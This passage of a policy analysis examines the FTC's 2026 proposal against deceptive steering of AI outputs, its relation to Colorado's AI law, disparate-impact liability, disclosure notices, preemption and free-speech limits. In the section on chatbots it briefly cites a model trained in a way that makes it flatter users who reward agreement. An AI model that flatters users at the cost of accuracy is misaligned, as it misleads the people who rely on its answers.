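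The FTC's standard also depends on the user's objective, which sometimes supports debiasing. Obermeyer and colleagues found that a hospital that wants to help its sickest patients gets a better output from a model trained to predict illness than from one trained to predict spending. For an insurer forecasting its bills, switching from spending to illness would make the output worse, so neither user can assume the original model is the more accurate one.

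ZwillGen goes too far when it argues that mitigating bias makes models more accurate. Its example is facial recognition, where early systems worked well for white men and poorly for others until developers used more varied training images. That improvement was real, because the label on a photograph is the person's identity, which is usually recorded correctly. But many debiasing methods change decisions without adding information, and Chen and colleagues found that they often lowered performance on the recorded labels. Some of those labels may be biased, but that is unlikely to explain all the losses.

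The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. According to Steptoe, the FTC's proposal is narrower and concerns deliberate steering away from what users want, so a bias correction that helps users get what they want should be allowed. However, ZwillGen reports that the FTC presents bias mitigation as putting "so-called 'equity'" ahead of truth, and a developer reading that might reasonably hesitate to make even a good correction.

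### Does avoiding disparate impact require altering outputs?

Colorado's law concerns decisions, which aren't true or false in the way estimates are. A lender told that an applicant has a 30% chance of default can still approve the loan. The lender may lose money, but the estimate is no less accurate. A law about who gets loans can therefore change lenders' decisions without making any model's output false.

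US lenders generally can't set cut-offs by race, so a lender worried about unequal approvals might prefer a model whose vendor had already evened out the scores across racial groups. The lender would never have to mention race, and might not know exactly what the vendor had done. This is probably the most realistic way a disparate-impact law could lead to false estimates.

Companies can often reduce unequal results without falsifying anything, for example by choosing a better target for the model to predict, leaving out a misleading input or collecting better data. But if the labels are right and base rates differ between groups, a company may reach a point where it can narrow the gap further only by making less accurate decisions. The disparate-impact standard doesn't normally require this, because the company can argue that its accurate model serves a legitimate need.

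The FTC doubts that this defence offers much protection. Its August 2026 statement on disparate impact cites a legal commentator, Alison Somin, who says that many employers act as though the defence gives them no real protection. If she is right, a law can distort a company's decisions even when the company would win in court. The FTC supports this claim with legal commentary but offers no data on what companies have done. By contrast, the lender Upstart rejected its monitor's advice on less discriminatory models, but it had agreed to the monitoring voluntarily, and a company facing a lawsuit might have given in.

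Anti-discrimination laws probably put more pressure on developers than on the companies that use their models. An employer that buys a hiring model knows which job it is filling and can explain why a test is relevant. The developer may know none of this, yet under Colorado's approach it could be liable for what the employer does. It might protect itself by making the model less predictive for every customer, including those with a good justification for using its predictions. Colorado could reduce this risk by putting liability mainly on whoever chooses how to use the model.

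### Hidden adjustments and disclosure

The FTC has good reason to object to hidden adjustments. The lender in the example paid for an estimate of default risk. If the vendor secretly lowered a correct estimate, the lender would set its interest rates too low and keep too little money in reserve. The lender would be just as misled if the vendor meant well or a state had demanded the change. A hidden adjustment also makes it harder for an auditor to tell whether the model or the lender's policy produced a disparity.

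Under the FTC's proposed policy, companies could pursue goals other than accuracy if they told users prominently enough to change what those users expect. According to an FTC extract in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company's notice would have to make clear that it "is prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested". A sentence buried in the terms of service would not be enough, and contradictory advertising could cancel out a one-time notice. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that the FTC treats errors caused by technical limitations as a separate problem.

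It is unclear what would count as a sufficient notice. Arnold & Porter ask whether a company could simply state that its outputs are designed to comply with anti-discrimination law. That statement would give a lender almost no information. A useful notice for a prediction model could fit on one page. It would name the recorded outcome the model was trained on, describe the adjustment, and report how accuracy changed in each group.

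Chatbots are much harder to cover, because developers shape their answers in many ways. ZwillGen gives the example of a model that flatters users, who tend to like being agreed with. Training it to be more balanced moves it away from what users reward and probably towards accuracy, and it isn't obvious whether the FTC would count this as steering. According to ZwillGen, the proposal exempts cybersecurity measures and limits on speech that the First Amendment does not protect. PPC Land notes that the proposal doesn't define where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins.

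An even-handed disclosure rule would also apply to models that nobody has debiased. A vendor that sold a spending forecast as a measure of medical need would mislead hospitals, even if it had never adjusted a score for any group. Deception under Section 5 doesn't generally require intent, so the FTC could already act against such a vendor. The FTC's proposal concentrates on deliberate steering, which draws attention away from this kind of error.

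### Would federal law override Colorado's?

The FTC Act has no clause that expressly overrides state law, so the FTC relies on an implied conflict. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* quotes the FTC's central claim that a state law clearly conflicts with Section 5 if it forces an AI company "to deceive its consumers". That seems right, but it applies only to state laws that require deception. Colorado's original law required companies to tell people more about their systems, and its replacement also focuses on disclosure.

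The FTC's own remedy makes the conflict harder to prove. If a prominent notice prevents deception, a company can comply with both laws by adjusting its model to satisfy Colorado and telling its customers that it has done so. Steptoe identifies the same option. To prove a conflict, the FTC would need to show that a state forbids the notice or that no notice could be clear enough.

It could also argue that a state law is an obstacle to the purpose of federal law, even if a company could obey both. Arnold & Porter suggest it might argue that laws like Colorado's pressure developers to make changes that are difficult to disclose fully. This argument is stronger for chatbots than for credit scores, but no court has ruled on it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, dispute the FTC's authority to override state law and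 object that its proposal is vague.

The proposal could still affect companies even if no court upholds it. A policy statement doesn't have the force of law, but companies can use it to predict whom the FTC may investigate. A developer might stop looking for biased labels because correcting them could attract an inquiry. The National Consumer Law Center expects the proposal to reduce compliance with anti-discrimination laws. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations have asked the FTC to withdraw it.

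### Who decides what is accurate?

Some critics worry more about a government agency judging what chatbots say than about discrimination. Fentonmiller compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress curbed the agency's powers. He also cites a Supreme Court decision that gave video games full First Amendment protection, and argues that the FTC has ignored it. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, distinguishes AI uses that are protected speech from those that are not.

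Under the ACLU's distinction, a chatbot's essay on the death penalty resembles a newspaper column, and a developer's choices about it resemble an editor's. An estimate that a borrower has a 30% chance of default is more like an instrument reading, which a buyer can check against what happens. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. This reply is strong when a company has advertised a specific level of accuracy, but weaker when the only promise is the one implied by selling a helpful chatbot, because the FTC would then have to decide that the answers themselves were slanted.

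A later Commission with different politics could use the same theory against a model it thought leaned right. The theory could also apply to federal pressure. According to Steptoe, the FTC lists responding to public pressure over politically sensitive outputs as one of the motives for steering. If a developer quietly changed its chatbot's answers to keep government customers under Executive Order 14319, its other users would have the same complaint.

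### The FTC's decision on disparate impact

On August 7, 2026, a week after comments closed, the FTC announced that it would no longer bring any disparate-impact cases, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). It will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* gives two reasons for dropping these cases and treats each as sufficient.

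One argument is that Congress never gave the FTC authority to bring discrimination claims under Section 5, which forbids "unfair" practices but, unlike civil rights statutes, doesn't mention discrimination or list protected groups. The FTC nevertheless began bringing "unfair discrimination" claims under it in 2022. Several were against car dealers who settled, so no court ruled on the theory. The FTC now also reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as covering only intentional discrimination. It acknowledges that some courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under that Act, but says they did not apply the test the Supreme Court set out in 2015.

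The other reason is that disparate-impact liability pushes businesses to base decisions on race, which the FTC considers unconstitutional and unfair to individuals. The agency argues that balancing results between groups is the only reliable protection against such claims, since almost any policy affects groups differently. It cites the legal scholar Gail Heriot, who promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group. She says she has not had to pay. Her challenge shows that the doctrine could reach many practices, but not how many would be unlawful, since an employer can justify a qualification that the job requires.

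The FTC also criticises the statistics in these cases, which often infer race from surnames and addresses. That is a good reason to demand better measurement, but it isn't evidence for or against a disparity.

The FTC goes further and says that disparate-impact liability serves no beneficial purpose, because the law already forbids intentional discrimination. The hospital algorithm is hard to reconcile with this view, because it could pass over sick Black patients without anyone needing to intend harm. Researchers found the problem by comparing groups, without a lawsuit, so the case doesn't prove that liability is necessary. But a company has a stronger reason to check its labels if it can be sued for unexplained disparities, and not only for intentional discrimination.

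Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* treats the August decision and the AI proposal as parts of one attack on civil rights enforcement. The two share an aim, but their legal reasoning conflicts. In August the FTC warned against discovering a sweeping new power in an old statute, and said that Congress must use "exceedingly clear language" to alter the balance between federal and state power. Colorado could quote that passage in defence of its own law. The FTC would answer that preventing deception has been its job since 1938, while fighting discrimination under Section 5 never was. That answer is good in a case against a company that misled its customers, but much weaker against a state law that a company can obey while telling its customers the truth.
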